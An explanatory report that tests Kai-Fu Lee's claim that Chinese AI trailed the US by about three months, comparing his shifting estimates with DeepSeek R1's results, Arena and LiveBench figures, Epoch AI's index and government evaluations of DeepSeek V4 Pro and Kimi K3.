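# Kai-Fu Lee's claim that Chinese AI trails the US by about three months

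## What Lee said in March 2025 and how his estimate has changed

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist and investor who helped establish Microsoft Research Asia, later headed Google's operations in China, and now chairs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. In March 2023 he founded 01.AI, a Beijing company, to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion within eight months, Fortune (2024) reported. On 25 March 2025 Reuters published an interview in which Lee estimated that China was probably three months behind the United States in some core AI technologies. The estimate was news because many Chinese technology executives had described themselves as far behind until early that year.

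A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading American ones, and they mostly keep them closed and charge for access. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Export controls are the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The lag is the number of months since the best American model first reached the level of the best Chinese model today. If the best Chinese model in July performs like the best American model of January, the lag is six months.

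### The Reuters interview

Lee spoke to Reuters in Hong Kong, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it described as cheaper to develop than its Western rivals. Lee said he had previously seen "a six to nine month gap and behind in everything", but now thought China was "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies" and "actually ahead in some specific areas". The full text appears in Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*.

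The article identifies only one area where China leads: infrastructure software engineering, roughly the code that gets large numbers of chips to train and run a model efficiently. Such a lead is in engineering skill and cost, so a company can have it and still have the weaker model.

Lee gave reasons for the three-month figure but no measurement. He said Chinese firms had learned to use chips and apply algorithms more efficiently, partly because US sanctions left them little choice. DeepSeek had also worked out how to produce step-by-step reasoning with a new form of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI had produced such reasoning first but kept it hidden from users. Lee seemed unsure how to rate DeepSeek's achievement, saying the company was "either catching up with the US, learning quickly, or maybe even more innovative now". Reasoning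 is the one core technology he discussed in any detail, so on the narrowest reading his estimate of about three months applies only to reasoning models.

The short version of Lee's claim leaves out most of this. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, ran the interview under a headline about China's AI gap with the US shrinking to three months, and Free Malaysia Today's headline is much the same. The Chinese shorthand 中美AI差距三个月 ("China-US AI gap, three months") is similar. All three omit "probably", the restriction to some core technologies, and the areas where Lee said China is ahead. They give a single gap between the two countries, which Lee had not done. The article's opening line, as printed by The Standard in Hong Kong, was more careful and put the gap at three months "in some areas". Leaving out "some of the core technologies" makes China look closer overall than Lee put it, but leaving out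 the areas where it leads makes it look further behind.

### Seven estimates in just over two years

At a private equity conference in September 2024, Lee said the language models of the top Chinese companies were six to nine months behind their American counterparts and less advanced Chinese models were about 15 months behind, NBC Chicago reported. The six-to-nine-month estimate matches what he later told Reuters he had "previously" thought.

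Lee recalled his earlier estimates less accurately in November 2025. The blogger mvark (2025), in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*, transcribed a Bloomberg interview in which Lee said Chinese developers were three to six months behind and that he had been saying so for a year and a half. But in September 2024, within that period, he had said six to nine months.

Lee gave his fullest explanation in early 2026, in *金融时报对话李开复* ("The Financial Times talks with Kai-Fu Lee"), after Eleanor Olcott told him that the consensus was now six to 12 months. He answered that DeepSeek's release had shortened the gap to "like three months", that Google's Gemini had since taken the lead and lengthened it to "perhaps 12 months", and that it would keep moving, "perhaps with six months as a midpoint". In retelling his March 2025 claim, he left out the qualifiers he had used then. The Chinese version he posted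 online also omits "like" and changes the midpoint to an average (均值) of about six months, which is a stronger claim because an average requires a series of measurements.

Lee also explained to Olcott how Chinese labs catch up, comparing it to the moon landing, where the first one is the hard one. Once an American lab has shown that something is possible, he said, Chinese teams find their own way to it, perhaps through reverse engineering, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) or different first principles. On this account, the gap varies with how recently an American lab has produced something new and how far the Chinese labs have got in reproducing it.

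Lee gave three more estimates in 2026. In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, an interview from about spring, he said Chinese models were six to nine months behind and "ninety to ninety-five percent as capable", on less than a tenth of the training budget. In another Bloomberg interview in September, he said Chinese open models offered the top level of six months earlier at a third of the price, according to *李开复重磅发声* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In November, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his estimate that Chinese open-weight models were six to 12 months behind those of the biggest American companies.

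| Date | Lee's figure | What he applied it to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 6 to 9 months | Language models of the top Chinese companies | NBC Chicago |
| March 2025 | "Probably" 3 months | "Some of the core technologies" | Free Malaysia Today |
| November 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models | mvark |
| Early 2026 | Perhaps 12 months, with 6 as a midpoint over time | Chinese models after Gemini took the lead | Olcott |
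| About spring 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Chinese models in general | Capgemini |
| September 2026 | 6 months | Chinese open models | 凤凰网 |
| November 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Chinese open-weight models | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The figures in the middle column don't quite form a trend line, because the subject changes from row to row. The last two cover only models that developers give away. That leaves out ByteDance, which Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes as the country's only closed frontier lab, and whose Doubao chatbot other Chinese labs fear. The "ninety to ninety-five percent" in the Capgemini interview is a score gap, meaning the difference between two models' results on the same day. Nobody can convert it into months without knowing which test Lee had in mind and how fast scores on it were rising.

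Lee also seems to have changed how he counts the lag. His September 2026 figure is the age of the American model that a Chinese model now equals. The 12-month estimate he gave after Gemini's release is hard to read that way, because the release of a stronger model doesn't change the age of the older American model that China's best already matches. He more likely was forecasting how long Chinese labs would need to match Gemini. Both measures are reasonable, but they can differ by many months on the same day, and he didn't specify in any of these interviews which he was using. Some of the change from three months to 12 is probably real, since he tied it to particular releases, but his statements don't provide enough information to determine how much.

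Lee's three-month figure was always an estimate of how quickly China follows, and his view of who makes the discoveries has hardly changed. Five days before the Reuters interview appeared, in Bloomberg's *彭博社对话李开复*, he repeated the argument of his book *AI Superpowers* that China catches up and builds great engineering products, while the US is better at breakthroughs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in November 2026 he still considered the US "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

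### Lee's access and his interest

Lee knows the Chinese AI industry firsthand. He has financed AI companies there and trained some of the people who run them, and 01.AI was still releasing its own models in October 2024. He has more of an outsider's view of the American labs. He told Olcott that US companies neither open their models nor publish papers, so Chinese developers have to work out for themselves how those models function.

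Lee also had a commercial interest in promoting DeepSeek. In the week before the Reuters interview, 01.AI launched Wanzhi, a platform that helps companies use DeepSeek's models, and Lee told Bloomberg that the firm had decided to "really bet on DeepSeek". He compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows and 01.AI's product to everything that makes the kernel usable. He told Reuters it was "courageous" for a start-up to keep investing in proprietary models. Days later, he made the same pitch at a technology forum in Beijing, and *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee* (Liang and Li, 2025) quoted him as calling the closed-source route "unsustainable". A bank or insurer considering software built around DeepSeek will want to know how far DeepSeek trails OpenAI, and an estimate of three months helps the seller.

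Lee's commercial interest is a reason to discount his March 2025 figure somewhat, but not to dismiss it. In September 2024, when 01.AI still competed as a model developer, he gave a figure that flattered neither his company nor his country. His 2026 estimates are also longer than the March 2025 one, even though 01.AI still builds on open models. But his commercial interest has shifted too, so the later estimates don't clearly go against it. By November 2025 he was saying that 01.AI would use whichever was better, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen, and "six months behind at a third of the price" is a sales pitch that works without a tiny gap.

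### Other informed estimates

Most other people who follow the field closely and give a number put the gap at three to nine months. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called it "narrow and fragile" without giving a number in the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

Nathan Lambert, who works on training open models at the Allen Institute for AI in the US and writes Interconnects, visited Chinese AI labs in April 2026, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.AI. Afterwards he wrote that he wondered whether Chinese models would always resemble the US frontier models "of 3-9 months ago". In an interview with Grace Shao, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, he narrowed this to six to nine months on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score models. In general use, he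 said, he had always found the closed models better "in ways that are hard to measure". He expected the gap to grow because Chinese labs lack the chips to serve very large models and the money to buy training data from highly paid professionals.

Lambert acknowledged weaknesses in his own judgment. He uses the open models less, and he finds it hard to remember what he was doing with AI six to nine months earlier, which he would need to compare with the present to estimate a lag in months. The visits did not help much, because companies usually had communications staff in the room and DeepSeek was not on the itinerary. He and Shao did hear a plausible cause for a lag of this size. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that American labs buy specialised datasets under exclusive contracts, and that Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to lapse and then pay a tenth or a twentieth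 of the price.

Figures like these also change when people repeat them. 虎嗅网's *美国AI研究员的中国之旅* (2026), a Chinese business site's version of a later interview with Lambert, gives six to nine months in its summary but five to six months in the description attached to the same page.

The rough agreement among these people is weaker evidence than it looks, because they hear each other's estimates. Olcott suggested "six to 12 months" to Lee before Lee answered, and Shao mentioned both three to six and six to nine before Lambert chose six to nine. Their judgment is still useful for things that test scores miss, such as whether a model holds up in daily work and whether insiders think the gap is growing or shrinking. But Lee's March 2025 claim is hard to check because he didn't specify which Chinese and American models he was comparing, on what tasks, or from what date he was counting. If a test found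 a gap of one month, or of eight, he could fairly reply that he had meant a different core technology.

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), published by the security company Recorded Future six weeks after the Reuters interview, put Chinese models three to six months behind. The report gives some account of how it measured the gap. It combined benchmark results and experts' assessments with Elo scores, which are computed from users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. By Elo scores, the gap had ranged from three to six months since January 2024, with brief dips below three. A model from Lee's own company, 01.AI, produced one of those dips in May 2024, four months before Lee put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind. By this measure, the gap narrowed much less than Lee told Reuters, and DeepSeek's model was not the first to come within about three months.

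Even for R1, the gap depends on which release date is used for OpenAI's o1. The analysts placed R1, released on 20 January 2025, less than three months behind o1, but they dated o1 to September 2024, which makes the gap four months. Elsewhere in the same report, they counted from o1's December release and got 34 days.

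## The DeepSeek evidence and the public leaderboards

### Dating R1 against o1

R1's lag is about four months if measured from o1-preview, the trial version OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, and about five weeks if measured from the full o1, released on 17 December. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists these release dates.

September is a good starting date for measuring how fast DeepSeek reproduced a new technique, because o1-preview was the first public demonstration that the technique worked. December is better for comparing quality, because R1 scored between o1-preview and the full o1 on Epoch AI's capability index and close to the full o1 on many individual tests.

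The lag on 25 March 2025, the day Lee's interview appeared, differs from both figures. R1 was still the strongest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, and the first American model at its level, the full o1, was 98 days old, which gives a lag of just over three months. This is the most favourable reconstruction of Lee's number, but nothing he told Reuters shows that he counted this way. Counting from o1-preview would give more than six months.

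Release dates also leave out models that a lab has built but not yet released. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, OpenAI showed o3, the successor to o1, and opened it to researchers for safety testing. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that o3 beat all earlier models in software engineering, competition mathematics and PhD-level science. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, three weeks after Lee's interview. So OpenAI already had a clearly better model when R1 roughly matched o1. DeepSeek presumably also had R1 running for a while before releasing it, and release dates don't show how long each lab had its model before release.

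### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), later published in Nature, describes the method in detail. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had learned to continue text but had no further training in answering questions. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, and had it write 16 attempts at each one. The program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and rewarded correct results. It also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

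The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the other 15 by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on the size of each adjustment. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the comparison gives no signal, so the method needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

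Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although this stage of training included no worked examples of either. But the answers from this first model, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the team started again from V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then repeated the reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 further examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

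Guo and colleagues set R1's results beside those of the full o1:

| Test | What it covers | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
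| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was about level with o1 on mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers. It was somewhat behind on science and far behind on factual recall. Lee's qualifier, "some of the core technologies", fits this pattern rather well.

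The comparison has weaknesses. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China. Guo and colleagues also removed the test questions they found in the training data, but they acknowledge that paraphrased questions could have remained, particularly from tests published before 2024.

The cost of R1 attracted as much attention as its scores. Guo and colleagues put it at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers training R1-Zero and R1 and creating some of the training data. It leaves out salaries and the earlier steps DeepSeek had already paid for, which were training V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) and trial runs on a smaller model. Several of the base model's design ideas were also older than R1, as Epoch AI's *What went into training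 DeepSeek-R1* points out, and one dates from DeepSeek's V2 model of 2024.

DeepSeek may also have had help from American models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites media reports that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They acknowledge in the paper that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI models, which may have passed on some knowledge indirectly. If this helped, R1's short lag depended partly on learning from American models.

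R1 is good evidence that one Chinese lab could follow one American advance within months, but it is weaker evidence about China as a whole. Stronger evidence would have to come from several labs doing the same with several techniques, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers may be unusually easy to reproduce. DeepSeek published its method and model, so other Chinese labs could build on them at once, but American labs could too. People also tend to measure the gap just after a strong Chinese release, when it is smallest. Over a longer period, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, with a range from four to 14.

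### Arena ratings and the Stanford figures

Leaderboards compare many models continuously, so they depend less on one launch. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Arena turns the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. Arena originally used the Elo method, which updates ratings after each contest, and later adopted the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A setting called style control tries to remove the effect of length, formatting and tone. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model with style control on.

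Stanford's AI Index has made Arena the usual source for a US-China gap in per cent. A chart from the 2025 edition, reproduced in The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*, shows the top American model at 1,385 and the top Chinese one at 1,362 in February 2025, a difference of 23 points, or 1.7%. On fixed benchmarks, the same edition reports that between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a programming test. But Stanford HAI lists both among the tests that models had nearly maxed out, and strong models get similar scores on such tests whether or not they are equally capable. On MMMU, which combines text and images, the lead was still 8.1 points.

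Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the gap in March 2026 as 2.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview 1,464, a difference of 39 points. The new edition revises the gap for February 2025 down to five points, or 0.4%. It uses a later export of Arena's ratings with style control on, which may explain the change. Its chapter highlights describe the gap as "effectively closed", but by its own figures the gap was wider in March 2026 than in February 2025.

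On Arena's scale, the leader's expected share of the vote, counting a tie as half, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. With a leader near 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which gives the American model about 56% of the vote and the Chinese one 44%. At the five-point gap of February 2025, the split would have been about 51 to 49.

The percentage has no natural meaning because the rating scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the 2.7% gap would become 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4%. The result also depends on which rating you divide by. Stanford HAI gives the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, which are the results of dividing the same 49-point gap by the higher and the lower rating, respectively.

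### Why a small score gap can be a long lag

Dividing the score gap by the monthly rise in the top rating gives a rough estimate of the lag in months. In Stanford's 2026 figures, the top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is about five months. If the top rating had risen by 20 points a month, the same gap would be about two months, and at three points a month it would be 13.

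Five months is approximate because ratings jump when labs release new models. Calculating the lag exactly would require the date when an American model first reached 1,464. Still, five months is much longer than "effectively closed" suggests, and Epoch AI's index points to a somewhat longer lag. In early March 2026, the best Chinese model on that index was at a level that American models had passed in August 2025.

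Long lags look small on Arena's scale because voters' preferences change slowly even when models improve a lot. By the same formula, voters would choose the American leader of March 2026 over that of February 2025 only about 64% of the time. If 13 months of frontier progress moves the vote from 50% to 64%, a 56% preference can easily reflect a lag of several months.

### How far to trust Arena

Arena is probably the most direct evidence available on questions such as which chatbot ordinary users would like better. Its ratings come from millions of votes on prompts that people chose themselves, and the voters don't know which company or country made the models they are judging. Developers also have no fixed list of answers to train on.

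A leaderboard based on users' votes is much weaker as a measure of the most advanced capabilities. Many prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the vote depends on taste. On a very hard prompt, the voter may be unable to tell which answer is right. Both problems push results towards 50-50 and make the gap between models look smaller. Style control removes some of the advantage of a long, well-formatted answer, but it can't correct for errors that voters miss.

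Developers can also tune models to Arena. In a 2025 analysis summarised by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued that companies able to test or swap variants outside the public record can gain an advantage, and that training on Arena-style data raises scores on Arena-style tests. Critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, which Meta disputed. Meta is American, so tuning doesn't necessarily favour Chinese models, but it does make the 39-point gap less reliable.

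### The "3 percent" of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". This figure comes from a different test than Stanford's 2.7%. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, reported it using LiveBench, a benchmark that scores models' answers to questions, puzzles and tasks. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The difference is 2.3 points, or just under 3% of the leader's score. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

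In Bloomberg Intelligence's series, the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 6% in June. The June figure is a record low only for that series, since Stanford's Arena figure had been lower in February 2025. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* also reported it as a record. Lea cautioned that such rankings change.

A percentage makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena, because LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, but it still depends on whether one counts points earned or points lost. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so the same result could be reported as DeepSeek losing 14% more points than the leader.

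China Daily also quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, who said the gap had narrowed to "about two to three months" since DeepSeek's breakthrough. The 3% figure doesn't support Zhang's estimate or Lee's without the date when an American model first scored 81.1 on LiveBench.

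## Capability indexes and independent tests

### How Epoch AI counts the lag

Converting scores into a time lag requires several years of dated scores on one scale. No single benchmark can supply them, because a test that could distinguish between the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, using a method from exam design called item response theory. As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, each model has one capability number, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Epoch AI fits all the results at once, so it can rate a model that hasn't been tested on every benchmark.

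Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model released by then and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. By this method, the Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months between January 2023 and early January 2026. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

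The gap reached its 14-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached the level of GPT-4. In the same month, a model from Lee's company came within three months of the frontier in Recorded Future's analysis of users' votes. Two reasonable measures of the gap therefore differed by almost a year.

### The lag on the day of Lee's interview

Epoch AI gives no figure for the lag on 25 March 2025, but one can be calculated from its table. R1 was the best Chinese model that day, with a score of 139.3. That is almost exactly halfway between the scores of two American models that had each led the index, OpenAI's o1-mini (136.4) and the full o1 (142.3), so the lag depends on which of the two R1 is compared with.

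| Counting from | Date | Lag on 25 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, the last US leader that R1 had matched | 12 September 2024 | 6.4 months |
| The point where a straight line between the two models reaches 139.3 | About 30 October 2024 | 4.8 months |
| o1, the first US model above R1 | 5 or 17 December 2024 | 3.6 or 3.2 months |

The two dates for o1 are when it was first published and when the version Epoch AI tested was released. Epoch AI's rule, as described, could count from either o1-mini or o1, but its published minimum of four months only makes sense with o1-mini. Counting from o1, R1 would have been about one month behind when DeepSeek released it.

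Lee's "probably three months" therefore agrees with one way of counting and is about half the lag given by the other. R1 scored between o1-mini and o1, so counting from o1-mini overstates the lag and counting from o1 understates it. The middle row would be the best estimate if the scores were exact, but R1's error range (136.9 to 141.2) overlaps those of both o1-mini (131.1 to 138.0) and o1 (140.0 to 143.9). If R1's true score were two points higher, it would count as equal to o1 under Epoch AI's rule, and the lag would drop from 6.4 months to 3.2.

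If China was three months behind, as Lee claimed, a Chinese model should have matched the best American model of late March by about the end of June. The best American model at that point was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0), which came out on the day of the interview. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 on 25 July, four months later, so Lee's estimate was fairly close.

Chinese models took much longer to match the next American model, OpenAI's o3 (146.8), which was released in April 2025. By the end of the year, more than eight months later, none had scored within a point of it. Epoch AI has since revised the scores, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December, is now just within a point of o3, which shortens the lag to seven and a half months. Chinese models took about eight months to reach the level of GPT-5, released in August 2025. On this index, a lag of about three months fits only the spring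 of 2025, at best.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Epoch AI relies partly on benchmarks whose questions are public. Developers can train on these questions, by accident or on purpose, or work hardest on the skills they measure. A held-out benchmark, whose tasks are not public, makes this much harder.

The US government tests Chinese models, partly on held-out benchmarks, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's new open-weight flagship, V4 Pro, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

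CAISI uses a simpler method similar to Epoch AI's. The probability that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). CAISI converts the capabilities into ratings on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. It rated V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, at 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore about 12 times V4 Pro's, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten.

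Some of the individual results were much closer than others:

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles (semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
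| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience: olympiad and research problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

The result is very different on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI found that on those, V4 Pro looks about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Someone relying on DeepSeek's report could have said in good faith that China was two months behind. The difference doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the test questions, because V4 Pro may really be strong in mathematics and science but weak at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles. DeepSeek's report left out the tests that showed the weaknesses.

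R1's reported scores call for similar caution. DeepSeek had reported that R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI later measured 25.4%. CAISI's scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators' because it gives models different tools and budgets, so DeepSeek isn't responsible for the whole difference. The two results nearly agree on GPQA, where a model only answers questions. The evidence that R1 equaled o1 was therefore weaker in software engineering than in mathematics.

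Readers have good reason to be wary of CAISI as a judge. It belongs to a government that regards China as a rival, and its superiors have been open about what they want its results to show. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published with CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Outsiders also can't check the questions in a private test such as PortBench.

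CAISI answers that it committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. It also published cost results that favour DeepSeek, with V4 Pro cheaper to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

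Choosing the tests in advance doesn't make them neutral, though. CAISI gave five domains equal weight, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles counted as much as three mathematics tests together. More weight on mathematics would have shortened the lag. Still, the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, made those puzzles, and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on them by 17 points. Epoch AI, which is independent of CAISI, also has Chinese models reaching GPT-5's level in spring 2026. That agreement is probably the best reason to take the eight-month estimate seriously.

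### Open-weight models against closed ones

Several of the shorter estimates from 2026 compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of where their developers are based. Britain's AI Security Institute published one in July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

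The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that take a long chain of steps to break into. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and on the networks it did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against applying any of these figures to other capabilities. It also measures each gap from one release date to another, when the Chinese model is newest.

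Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a score gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models from January to about May 2026. The four-month figure is probably a little low. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap corresponds to about seven months. And when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April, Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model with a higher score, was already five months old.

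None of these is strictly a gap between China and the US, because OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, and Alibaba and ByteDance keep some of their strongest models closed. The open-weight figure would overstate China's lag if the best Chinese model were closed, and understate it if the best open-weight model were American. So far this has made little difference on Epoch AI's index, because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the best Chinese models have mostly been open-weight. In April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2.

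### Kimi K3

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is the strongest evidence against the view that China is well behind. Released on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. It came third on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released one week earlier. It also led Arena's ranking for building web pages.

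Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his view that a lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Lambert, who had put the lag at six to nine months in the spring, wrote on Interconnects that it was now perhaps three to five. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated a lag of at least four months, most likely six. He pointed out that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which usually meant using far more tokens than its American rivals did.

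Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of index. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which supports Fedasiuk's "weeks". But agent work and short programming problems made up 58% of that index. The same calculation using a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 gave 4.4 to 5.3 months, and trend lines through all the leading models gave about six. That score could be off by two or three points, or roughly two months, but the ECI still doesn't support a gap of weeks. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks included none on cybersecurity and very little hard mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

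K3 did worst in the hacking tests. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked it to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models. Those models reached the most serious stage, running any code they chose on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never did. In a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, though K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts.

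The testers called these results preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the 41 flaws, so its error range is wider than other models', and the testers did not give a lag in months. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so K3 was compared against capabilities that ordinary customers cannot fully access.

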